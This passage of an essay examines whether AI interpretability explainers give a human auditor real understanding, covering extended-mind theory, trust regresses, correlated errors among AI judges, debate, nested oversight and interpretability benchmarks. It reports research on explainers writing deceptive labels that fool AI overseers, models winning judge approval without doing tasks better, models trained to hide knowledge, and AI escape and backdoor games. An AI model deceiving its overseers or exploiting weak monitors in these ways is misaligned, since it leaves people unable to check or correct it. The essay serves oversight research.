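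Both sides expect Anna to predict the model's behaviour better with the explainer than without it, so her test results can't settle which side is right. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that an agent depends on her tools whether they are part of her thinking or only influence it. If an employer wants to know whether Anna can still audit a model when the explainer fails, that dependence matters more than whether the explainer is part of her mind.

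### When a success belongs to the person

Duncan Pritchard, whose house-fire example supports factivism, also thinks that a person knows something only if her true belief comes from a reliable process integrated into her *cognitive character*, the settled abilities and habits with which she forms beliefs. Her success in reaching a true belief must be due to her to a significant degree.

Keith Lehrer used the story of Mr Truetemp to argue that reliability isn't enough for knowledge. A surgeon secretly puts a device in Truetemp's brain that gives him correct beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp accepts these beliefs without knowing where they come from or why they are always right. Many philosophers deny that he knows the temperature, even though the device is inside his skull, always available and never doubted. If they are right, a tool can meet most of the conditions set for Otto's notebook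 without giving its user knowledge.

Practice with a tool can produce the integration that Truetemp lacks. Some blind people use a device that turns camera images into patterns of touch on the skin. At first they have to work out what the patterns mean, and they learn by moving around and reaching for things. Later they simply notice a chair in front of them, and it seems right to say they know it is there.

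Anna could train herself on an explainer in a similar way. She could start with circuits that people have already worked out, compare the explainer's accounts with the published ones, and learn which kinds of claims it tends to get wrong. She could then rely on it where it had been accurate and check it more carefully elsewhere. Her training would be less dependable than the blind person's, because the blind person can always reach out and touch the chair, while nobody has an independent account of most features in a large model. Good results on famous circuits may also mislead Anna, since the explainer may just be repeating the published analysis.

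### Endorsing and checking

Anna's training involves a lot of checking, which seems to conflict with automatic endorsement. *What 'Extended Me' Knows* (Clark, 2015) presents this conflict as a dilemma. The more a device looks like part of a person's mind, the less it looks like something she can handle with skill and care. Otto doesn't assess his notebook each time he opens it, any more than Inga assesses her memory. But if he never assesses it, he seems to deserve little credit when it is right. The dilemma assumes that a person who knows something must be aware, to some extent, of where her knowledge comes from, and that a tool can become part of her thinking only if she is mostly unaware of it.

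Clark tries to escape the dilemma by assigning much of the checking to unconscious processes. He draws on the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and gives more weight to sources it estimates to be reliable. On this view, someone can be careful with a tool without stopping to think about it.

This works well for some tools. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and doesn't question its instructions while the trip seems to be going well. If it sends her the wrong way, she will probably find out within minutes. Someone who reads a verbalizer's account of what a model was planning seldom gets such feedback, because the model may never do anything that exposes a mistake. Anna's brain can't learn to discount errors she never discovers, so she has to look for them deliberately.

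Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that language models fail the classical conditions for extending the mind when people use them well. Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but people should fact-check a language model, so they are consulting it rather than extending their minds with it. People who don't check it are no better off, because Margondai and colleagues also interpret the experiments as showing that automatic endorsement is the main way teams of people and AI systems fail.

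Clark has been more optimistic. In a 2025 paper cited by Margondai and colleagues, he, Paul Smart and Robert Clowes point out similarities between how engineers build language models that retrieve information from an external store and how the extended-mind thesis describes people. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, Clark says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with "more personalized A.I." He says this depends on whether the information stored outside is properly integrated with what the brain knows. Information from an explainer that needs constant checking may not meet that condition.

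Counting the explainer as part of Anna's mind would also create a problem. *Extended circularity* argues that defenders of extended cognition must satisfy a further condition on knowledge, and that their attempts to do so seem to end in a new kind of circular reasoning. Circularity could arise if the explainer were part of Anna's mind and she used it to check its own output. She would be like someone who doubts her memory and checks it by trying to remember again.

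### AI extenders

To avoid the conflict over endorsement, Margondai and colleagues prefer the description *AI extender*. *AI Extenders* (2019), by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, defines a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person and enables or improves her thinking. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI. When she loses the extender, she loses all of its benefit, and sometimes she ends up worse off than before she had it because her own skill has weakened.

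They write A[E] for a person A with an extender E, and distinguish this from other ways of using AI. In a collective, which they write as A + E, the person and the machine work together. In outsourcing, the person hands over the whole task and receives the result. She can also *internalise* the machine's method, learning it until she no longer needs the machine.

Their main example is translation. Someone who gives a program a whole novel and takes the finished translation is outsourcing the job. If she studies the result and learns some elegant ways to translate a phrase, she has internalised part of it. Someone who knows a little of both languages might instead work through the text with the program, leaving the easy passages to it and correcting whatever makes no sense. She is using the program as an extender, and together they can translate much better than either could alone.

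On this account, a person can check a tool and still be extended by it. The translator controls the program partly because she notices where it fails. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also doubt that people need to understand how such a tool works, since a writer doesn't need to have a pen explained.

Much of what people do with AI explainers doesn't fit the description, though. When Anna asks about Tom and Lucy and repeats the answer, she is outsourcing. Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider a lack of autonomy crucial to an extender, but the agent chooses its own experiments, so Anna and the agent are at most a collective. A verbalizer is a better candidate because it puts into words an activation that Anna has chosen, and she decides what to do with the result.

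Even so, the translator has an advantage over Anna. She knows some of both languages, so she can notice a bad sentence. Anna can't tell that the verbalizer's text misdescribes an activation by looking at the numbers herself, because nobody can read them.

### Understanding that belongs to a group

If the agent is too independent to be part of Anna, perhaps the two form a group, and the group understands the model. This claim differs from the one about Otto. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes theories of the extended mind, which concern whether a resource belongs to one person's cognitive system, from theories of distributed cognition, which concern how cognitive work is spread across people, objects and established practices.

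Edwin Hutchins developed the idea of distributed cognition by watching the crew of a US Navy ship work out its position near land. Sailors on the two sides of the ship measured the directions of landmarks, another recorded them, and another drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's position. Hutchins treated the whole team, with its instruments and charts, as the system that did the calculation, because no single sailor did all of it.

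John Hardwig found a similar dependence in science. His essay *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. He concludes that either only the group knows the result, or each physicist can know it without having all the evidence. Both options are uncomfortable for philosophers who think a rational person should always judge the evidence for herself.

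Neither example shows that a group can *understand* something that none of its members understands. The crew could find the ship's position by following the procedure, without anyone on board knowing why the method works. In a physics collaboration, each specialist understands her own part, and at least some people usually understand how the parts fit together. If only the agent can connect the parts of a circuit, calling the result a group achievement doesn't help Anna connect them.

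She might still be justified in relying on the agent, as physicists are in relying on one another. Hardwig argued in a later essay that such reliance involves trusting a colleague to be truthful, competent and conscientious, and to know the limits of her competence. Other scientists can question the colleague, look at her earlier work and hold her responsible for what she reports.

People can question an AI explainer too, and it may answer at greater length than a busy colleague would. But its explanation for a conclusion may not describe what led it there. If Anna asked the agent why it concluded that head 9.9 was sensitive to social contexts, it might give a good reason that played no part in its analysis. Human colleagues sometimes do the same, so the difference is one of degree.

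An explainer can also build a track record, and an agent's log of its experiments may be more complete than a scientist's notes. However, developers often replace their models, and one version's successes are weak evidence that the next will be reliable. An explainer's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to its accuracy. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models mostly gave their confidence as 80% to 100%, whether or not they were right. The study is old for this field, but the agent's confident mistakes about head 9.9 suggest that newer explainers can have the same problem.

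The clearest difference is accountability. Telakivi and colleagues describe a morally responsible agent as someone to whom a community can properly address its demands and expectations. Colleagues have some reason to trust a scientist because they know she could lose her job and reputation for inventing data, but a verbalizer has neither to lose. People can blame the company that trained it or the person who relied on it, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that companies may try to leave responsibility with the user, as software licences usually do. Anna could then have to answer for a conclusion she had no way to check.

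### From memory to understanding

Otto can use an address as soon as he reads it, but a person can have information about a model without understanding it. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman whose bank has refused her a mortgage because an AI system gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the calculation. She still has no idea why she got 550. Nobody could hold all those numbers in their head, and Cappelen and Dever add that even doing so might not give any real insight.

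In this case, the parity principle counts against extension. If having all the numbers in her head would not help the woman understand her score, having them in a notebook would not help either. The same is true of an explainer that gives only answers. If part of Anna's brain supplied the name "Tom" when she read the sentence about Tom and Lucy, and the right name for every similar sentence, without giving her any idea why, she would be like Truetemp with his thermometer. People might disagree about whether she knew the answers, but few would say she understood why they were right. An external device that did the same job would give her no more understanding.

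The case would be different if the hidden part of Anna's brain supplied reasons that she could connect with other things she knew and use in the next case. Much ordinary understanding may work like this, because people rarely know how a reason came into their minds. By the parity principle, an explainer that supplied reasons in the same way could be part of her understanding.

Some philosophers would reply that understanding requires *grasp*, and that one person can't grasp something for another. If grasp is the conscious experience of seeing how things fit together, it probably occurs entirely in the head, as Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may. But Hazlett's man with the chewed pillow seemed to understand what had happened without any special feeling. If grasp consists of abilities like those on Hills's list, whether a person can have it together with a tool depends on what she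 may use when she exercises them. Hernández-Orallo and Vold raise a similar problem about college exams, which students could take with or without their extenders.

A test of understanding that forbids all tools would be too strict. A mathematician who can't work through a long proof without pen and paper may still understand it. Clara might need a diagram of the circuit's 26 heads to predict what would happen if someone removed one of them, but failing without the diagram would not show that she had never understood the circuit. A large model has far too many parts for anyone to hold in mind. If only unaided understanding counts, people have no hope of understanding such a model in any detail, however good their instruments become. This is probably the best argument for counting an explainer as part of a person's understanding.

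However, the mathematician and Clara themselves still infer the conclusion from the reasons. When Anna asks about Tom and Lucy, the explainer does this for her. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* considers the possibility that AI lets people "behave as if they have enhanced natural intelligence", which describes Anna's position well. If behaving that way were enough for understanding, everyone with access to the explainer would understand GPT-2 small about equally well, including people who had never heard of an attention head.

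Accepting an outside suggestion can sometimes be a person's own achievement. In an example from Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, a speaker is searching for a word to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it at once because she recognises it as the word she was looking for. Anna has no such way of recognising the right explanation. Without further evidence, "name mover" and "human recipient identification" might sound equally good to her.

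The consequences are most serious when the explainer is wrong. Suppose the developer replaces it overnight with a version that explains the same heads less accurately. If Anna's understanding was partly in the explainer, she now understands less than she did yesterday and has no sign of it. Clara might notice, because some of the new answers would conflict with what she can work out herself. An auditor's job is to catch mistakes in AI systems, including any she relies on. For that job, an explainer whose mistakes Anna can't detect is a poor candidate for part of her own understanding, even if she uses it as constantly as Otto uses his notebook.

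## Formal argument: how the explaining system can itself be checked

Anna can't inspect the workings of her explainer, so she needs some other reason to believe what it writes. She might have one if something has checked the explainer, but then she needs a reason to believe the check. This is the trust regress. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Anna has good reason to rely on an opaque explainer only if something has checked it or its explanations.
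2. Whatever does the checking can make mistakes, so she also needs good reason to rely on the checker.
3. If the checker is opaque too, she has that reason only if something has checked the checker.
4. The same is true of every later checker that is opaque.
5. So the series of checks goes on for ever, or it comes back to a system that is already in it, or it stops at something Anna trusts on other grounds.

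Ancient Greek sceptics used an argument of this form against every claim to knowledge, and philosophers have defended all three ways out.

Nobody can carry out infinitely many checks, and even a long finite series is weak if it consists only of each system judging the next. If ten systems each have a 95% chance of judging the next one correctly, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten judgements are right is only about 60%.

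A circular arrangement, in which two explainers check each other, is easier to set up. Their agreement is good evidence if their errors are independent, but two explainers that learned the same mistake from similar training text will also agree.

Stopping the chain of checks somewhere doesn't necessarily require understanding how the last tool works. A shopkeeper can test a scale by putting a one-kilogram weight on it, without knowing how the scale works. If it weighs the metal correctly, it will almost certainly weigh a kilogram of flour correctly too. Anna could similarly test an explainer on features that people already understand, but it is much less clear that success there carries over to features nobody has studied.

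### A thousand labels and a checker

Suppose an explainer writes 1,000 labels, of which 100 are false. A second AI system, the checker, flags 80% of the false labels and mistakenly flags 5% of the true ones. It lets through 20 false labels and 855 true ones, so 2.3% of the labels that pass are false. If another checker has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, only 0.5% of the labels that pass both are false.

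Now suppose the checker can't recognise half of the false labels as false, perhaps because it has learned the same wrong associations as the explainer. It passes all 50 of those and 10 of the other 50. Adding another checker that misses the same 50 barely helps.

| Checkers | False labels that pass | All labels that pass | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| One, no blind spot | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
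| Two, independent errors | 4 | 816 | 0.5% |
| One, blind to half the false labels | 60 | 915 | 6.6% |
| Two, same blind spot | 52 | 864 | 6.0% |
| Three, same blind spot | 50 | 822 | 6.1% |

The third checker makes things slightly worse, because almost no false labels that it can detect are left, but it still throws out 5% of the true ones. Anna may not notice the problem if she tests the checker only on the kinds of false label it can detect, because it will catch 80% of those whether or not it has a blind spot.

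She could also check some labels herself. If she picks 50 of the 915 at random and judges each one correctly, she has only about a 3% chance of finding no false labels. A small sample is therefore good evidence about the overall error rate.

Her sample is poor evidence about rare errors. If one of the 915 labels were false, her sample would include it only about 5% of the time, and she would have to check about 870 labels to have a 95% chance of finding it. The error rate also counts all labels equally. For an audit, one wrong label on a feature involved in deception could matter more than 59 wrong labels on features for punctuation.

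Random sampling gives even less protection against deliberate errors. A deceptive explainer would need only a few false labels in the right places, and it could word them so that Anna would accept them. Checking all 915 labels wouldn't help then, because she would misjudge the false ones. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) found that language models can write misleading labels that an AI overseer accepts.

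### How independent AI checkers are

Researchers have measured how often AI systems make the same mistakes when they act as judges and pick the better of two answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, took five small models whose weights anyone can download and gave each one two styles of prompt, which made ten judges. On 1,133 pairs with known right answers, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

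n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between them. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a very large panel with this correlation would carry no more information than about five independent judges.

More accurate judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between leading models barely changed after adjusting for how hard the small models found each pair, which suggests that it didn't arise simply because some pairs were hard for everyone.

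Other research also finds that errors become more alike as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that people would come to depend more on AI oversight at the same time, because the remaining mistakes would be harder for them to see. Choosing a checker from another company may not help Anna much. Although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three of Google's Gemini models were with one another. A different kind of system may also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, which is another kind of judge.

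When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

None of these experiments tested feature labels, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. Explainers were probably trained on many of the same interpretability papers, so I expect some overlap. If Anna relies on agreement between explainers, she has to trust that they don't share the mistakes that matter to her. Disagreement is more dependable evidence, because when two explainers give incompatible labels, at least one label is wrong and Anna knows which feature to check.

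### Whether checking is easier than explaining

A sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. If explanations of AI models are like this, a person or a weaker AI system could check an explanation without being able to produce it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) tries to extend this advantage to answers too complicated to check directly. It proposes that two AI systems answer a question and take turns arguing, after which a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

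They show how this could work with debaters who count the prime numbers below a very large number. The judge could never check the total directly. Alice, one of the debaters, has to state the total for the whole range and for its lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks out that half. Alice then has to divide it in the same way. For the numbers up to a billion, about 30 rounds narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

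Computer scientists have a precise way to describe what debate adds. Let H be a judge that can answer in *polynomial time*, meaning roughly that the work stays manageable as questions get longer. Problems that H can solve alone form the class P. If an AI system supplies an answer x and H only has to check it, the problems are those in NP. A debate with one reply asks whether Alice can make a statement x such that H still sides with her whatever Bob replies:

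∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Here q is the question and y is Bob's reply. When the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for what people and real AI systems might do. They say debate works in practice only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters competed to choose the pixels.

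The debaters in that experiment could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody reveals the coin. Explanations of AI models can often meet this condition, because ordinary software can repeat a measurement. For example, an opponent could have used the agent's own measurements to refute its claim that head 9.9 doesn't pass on the identity of a name. Anna could then have repeated the relevant measurement and decided the debate without understanding the rest of the analysis. She would have more trouble judging a debate about whether a model was "planning", since no single measurement settles that. And if both debaters tended to miss the same errors, neither would point them out to her.

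Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original debate proposal could require an honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many. The protocols still require evidence that the judge can check.

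*Amplification*, a related proposal by Paul Christiano, divides the work instead of making it a contest. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and passes them to AI assistants, which may split them again, until the questions are small enough for a person to judge. Anna could ask separately what each head in the indirect-object circuit attends to, what it writes, and what happens when someone disables it. But she could get correct answers to all of these and still be misled about the circuit. Unless somebody thought to ask about all three name movers together, she would not learn that other heads can take over from them.

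### When the checker is the weaker system

Anna might prefer to stop at a simpler explainer that she has used for years, or one too limited to mislead her on purpose. She would then have to trust that it was good enough to catch a stronger system's mistakes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of success depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which a *Guard* tries to catch or resist a *Houdini*, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

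p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_H and E_G are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard in that game. The researchers then worked out how these ratings rose with general ability, which they took from a public leaderboard where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used the results to calculate the chance of success for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Extra steps can still help, because each one covers a smaller gap.

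The calculation covered a gap of 400 points in general ability, where voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate, where the Guard was the judge and random guessing would be right half the time. It was 13.5% in Mafia, a game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them, 10.0% when the Guard had to spot a backdoor in a computer program, and 9.4% in a role-play about an AI system trying to escape from a company.

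Some details are more encouraging. More capable models made better debate judges but were no better at winning debates. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often mainly because their backdoors worked more often, and the working backdoors were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues also warn that their games are simple and that the Houdinis deceived only because they were prompted to. The nested figures are projections from single games, played by models that are now well behind the best.

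*FormalJudge* (2026) supports the concern about weaker checkers and suggests a partial remedy. It tested AI judges on records of AI agents, some of them deceptive. The judges became less accurate as the agents became more capable, and asking them to reason step by step did not reliably help. In the proposed system, a language model only extracts simple facts from the record, and a *solver*, a program that applies fixed logical rules, works out what follows from them. Using this system, a judge with 7 billion parameters did well on agents with 72 billion. Anna would still have to trust the language model to get the facts right, but no longer to reason correctly from them.

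It is less clear whether the gap in ability itself causes the trouble. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) examines what happens when a model in training learns to win an AI judge's approval without doing the task any better. The cause may be the difference in ability between the model and the judge, or it may be the judge's own limits. Anna would like it to be the judge's limits, because a checker that was good enough today would then still be good enough for a stronger explainer next year. However, the main experiments used judges at least as large as the model in training. The one smaller judge was about as good at the maths problems as that model, so the experiments include no clear case of a weaker system judging a stronger one.

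### Eliciting latent knowledge

A capable checker would still be a problem if it didn't report what it knew. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose pictures people like. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake in front of the camera. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the diamond would be gone. The problem is how to train it to tell people this.

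An obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a part that answers questions using the system's internal states, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in training: a *direct translator*, which reports what the system has worked out, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the picture. Their answers differ only when the picture would fool a person, and people can't supply correct training answers for those cases. If people mislabel some of these cases, training will favour the human simulator.

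An explainer that learns from human approval is in the same position as the reporter. If its developers reward it for labels that experts accept, it might learn to describe what a feature does, or it might learn to write what an expert would expect to read. Both strategies produce the same label on a well-known circuit, but they could produce different labels for a feature that works in a way no expert has thought of, which is where Anna most needs help.

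Christiano and colleagues considered whether debate or amplification could solve this by helping people understand more of the system's knowledge. Even assuming that these methods produced capable, honest assistants, they found a way the plan could fail. Training a model to predict things may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that people can follow. For example, it might take much less computation to train a model to predict how a protein folds than to train one that can explain why it folds that way. Honest assistants would then have less knowledge than the system they were helping people question. The researchers don't claim this failure is likely, but they were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case.

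Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into a theorem. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the system itself considers most probable. Formally, when the question is about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible answer y′

where Pr_A is probability according to the system's own model of the world and o is what it observes. Under suitable conditions, a capable and well-informed system's honest answers will all be true, so rewarding true answers looks like a good way to get honesty.

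Friedl and colleagues prove that doing well in training doesn't guarantee that a system won't imitate its evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that the system can learn, every system that does as well as possible will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that treats all perfect performers equally may still produce the imitator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't cover methods that favor some internal workings over others. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability might provide the feedback for such a method. But if the system being trained is itself an explainer, someone would first have to explain how it works.

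### Planted truths and interventions

Researchers can check an AI auditor's answers without relying on another AI system if they plant the right answer in the model being audited. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model acted as if it knew the user was a woman but said it didn't know the user's gender. The researchers then tested which techniques helped an AI auditor guess the secret.

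The most successful techniques involved writing the start of a model's answer and letting the model continue it. They did not involve examining the model's internals, so an auditor can pass this kind of test without explaining how the model works internally.

Anna would also have to trust that planted secrets resemble those models acquire on their own. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for a realistic test model. It should hold back its best answers only when it predicts that the overseer doesn't know the truth, it should resist attempts to extract the knowledge, and it should retain that knowledge. The strongest model trained for the paper resisted such attempts substantially better than earlier ones, so an explainer that did well on the earlier models may have had an easy test. Even a perfect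 test model contains only the kinds of secret its makers thought of.

An intervention tests an explanation directly on the subject model. If a label implies that disabling a head will change the output, ordinary software can disable the head and record what happens. The result doesn't depend on whether an explainer is honest or whether two checkers share a blind spot, so interventions are a natural place to end the regress of checking each checker with another.

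Anna still has to trust the step from the English label to a prediction about numbers. "Name mover" and "human recipient identification" both imply that head 9.9 will favour Mary when John gives her a drink, so an intervention on that sentence can't distinguish between them. Someone has to think of a case where their predictions differ, such as the acronym task. If the explainer chooses the cases as well as writing the label, it could leave out the ones that would count against the label, by oversight or on purpose.

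### Proofs about a model

A proof can cover every case, so no one has to choose which ones to check. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small models to prove how accurate those models must be. They trained 151 small networks, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The models attended much more strongly to larger numbers and copied the number they attended to. When a number increased by one, the attention it received more than tripled.

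Each proof has two parts. One is a computation C that takes a model's weights and produces a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number can never be higher than the model's true accuracy:

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every model M of this type

The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and would be impractical for a large model. A shorter proof used part of the explanation to rule out most of the cases, which took about four million times fewer operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that used the whole explanation were about one-sixteenth as long as that, but the best of them guaranteed an accuracy of only about 70%. Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher when the explanation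 was closer to what the model did.

A formal proof makes it possible to use an explainer without trusting it. Suppose Anna built a proof on her explainer's account of how a model works. If the account were wrong, the guarantee would be weak or the proof would fail, but she would not get a false guarantee. She would still have to trust the mathematical argument and the computer that ran the calculation, as mathematicians do with the four-colour theorem.

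This is hard to extend to larger models. The parts of a model that an explanation leaves out look like noise, and a proof has to assume that this noise does as much harm as possible. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, each with a small error. The worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. Errors have many more chances to build up in a model with many layers.

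Anna would also have to state exactly what she wanted to prove. This is easy when the task is finding the largest of four numbers. To prove that a chatbot was honest, she could start from Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty. That definition refers to what the system itself considers most probable, so she would first need a way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its weights.

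## Benchmark experiments: explanations compared with known or published answers

Researchers can test an explainer on problems that people have already solved, even though they can't prove what a chatbot believes. They have built several benchmarks to do this. For some, they built the system to be explained, so they know how it works. Others use a trained model that people had already analysed by hand, and treat the published analysis as the right answer.

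### Functions with a hidden rule

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 small functions and wrote down what each one does. An explainer tested a function by repeatedly choosing an input and seeing the output, then wrote a description when it was ready. It could not look inside the function. About 1,000 of the functions take numbers and another 1,000 strings of letters. The rest imitate parts of a language model. For these, the researchers instructed the language model Vicuna to follow a rule, such as scoring how closely a word is related to road transport, or giving the capital of any country outside Asia.

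The best explainer, an agent that ran on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. In one run, it studied a curve that drops from 9.7 to 0.7. It tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and measured values of 8.05 at an input of 5 and 0.76 at an input of 8, but its final description put the drop between −6 and 0.

The agent's score depended heavily on how strictly the researchers graded it. When the agent had to write code that gave the right output on ten test strings, it succeeded for 23% of the string functions. In a more lenient test of the same functions, another model read the agent's written description and picked which of three examples fitted it. The agent scored 82% on this test, compared with 33% for random guessing. A description can evidently be clear enough to identify a matching example but too vague to reconstruct the function.

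The agent did not always do better by choosing its own experiments. On the functions that score words for their relation to a topic, it scored 56%, while GPT-4 scored 89% by reading ten prepared examples. Agents tended to start with common words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds to words about the study of spiders. On factual relations such as countries and capitals, GPT-4 did best when it read the examples first and then experimented, scoring 92%, compared with 78% from its own experiments alone and 74% from prepared examples alone.

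These figures describe models from 2023. The next step was to give such agents better tools. MAIA, the agent for image models, could generate and edit pictures. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) tested MAIA on both real neurons and artificial ones with known descriptions, and found its descriptions comparable to those of human experts. Its successor, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), could write code more freely and reuse results from earlier experiments.

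*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that using MAIA with GPT-4o to describe 100 neurons cost about $65 for one image model and $116 for another. The first run produced no description for about 10 neurons in the first model and 20 in the second, so the researchers had to run MAIA on them again.

### Six published circuits

A function with a hidden rule is much simpler than a circuit in a trained model. To test an agent on real circuits, Haklay and colleagues collected six published analyses, whose circuits ranged from 8 attention heads to 64. Two concern the indirect-object task, in GPT-2 small and in another small model, Pythia-160M. In the other four tasks, a model has to:

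- complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32;
- finish an acronym;
- recall the colour of an object in a list;
- recall which object is in which box.

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and studied one component at a time. It could see where an attention head attended, run interventions, and use a *logit lens*, which converts a component's output into the words it makes more likely. Claude then sorted the components into groups that seemed to do the same job.

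GPT-5 read each of the agent's descriptions and chose the closest match among that circuit's published descriptions. The agent got credit if GPT-5 chose the one the original researchers had given that component. The test is lenient because a description only has to be closer to the right answer than to the alternatives, and the acronym circuit has only three. "Human recipient identification" would probably pass as a match for "name mover".

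Haklay and colleagues ran the component analysis three times for each task, and the agent made 6,382 tool calls in all. For comparison, they gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools and had it describe each component in a single pass. Both systems came fairly close to the published analyses, but neither consistently matched them, and the agent did not consistently outperform the single pass.

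One possible explanation is that the experiments the agent chose added little to the fixed set. Another is that they added something the scoring did not measure. For example, the agent tested the indirect-object head on a sentence about a company and its client to see whether the head worked only for people, which the single pass could not do. But the score depends only on which published description the final text most resembles, so the agent got no credit for finding where a pattern stops. Haklay and colleagues regard this kind of testing as a key advantage of the agent. They may be right, but their scores are not evidence for it, and for head 9.9 the extra experiments led the agent to wrongly limit its description to humans.

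### Doubts about the answer key

Some of the agent's apparent mistakes may have been mistakes in the published analyses. One analysis had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

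That result means the benchmark could penalise an explainer for describing the head accurately. The published label could still be correct, because a head may behave differently in indirect-object sentences than in ordinary text.

The analysis of the box task has a similar problem on a larger scale. It assigns 40 heads to a group of "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the box that the question is about. Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 on 500 examples. One head attended most strongly to the right object in 90% of cases and another in 2%, and 28 of the 40 did so in less than half. Some heads favoured a wrong object more often than not. The published description may fairly summarise the group, but an explainer that looked closely at an individual head would have good reason to disagree with it.

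### Reciting the circuit from memory

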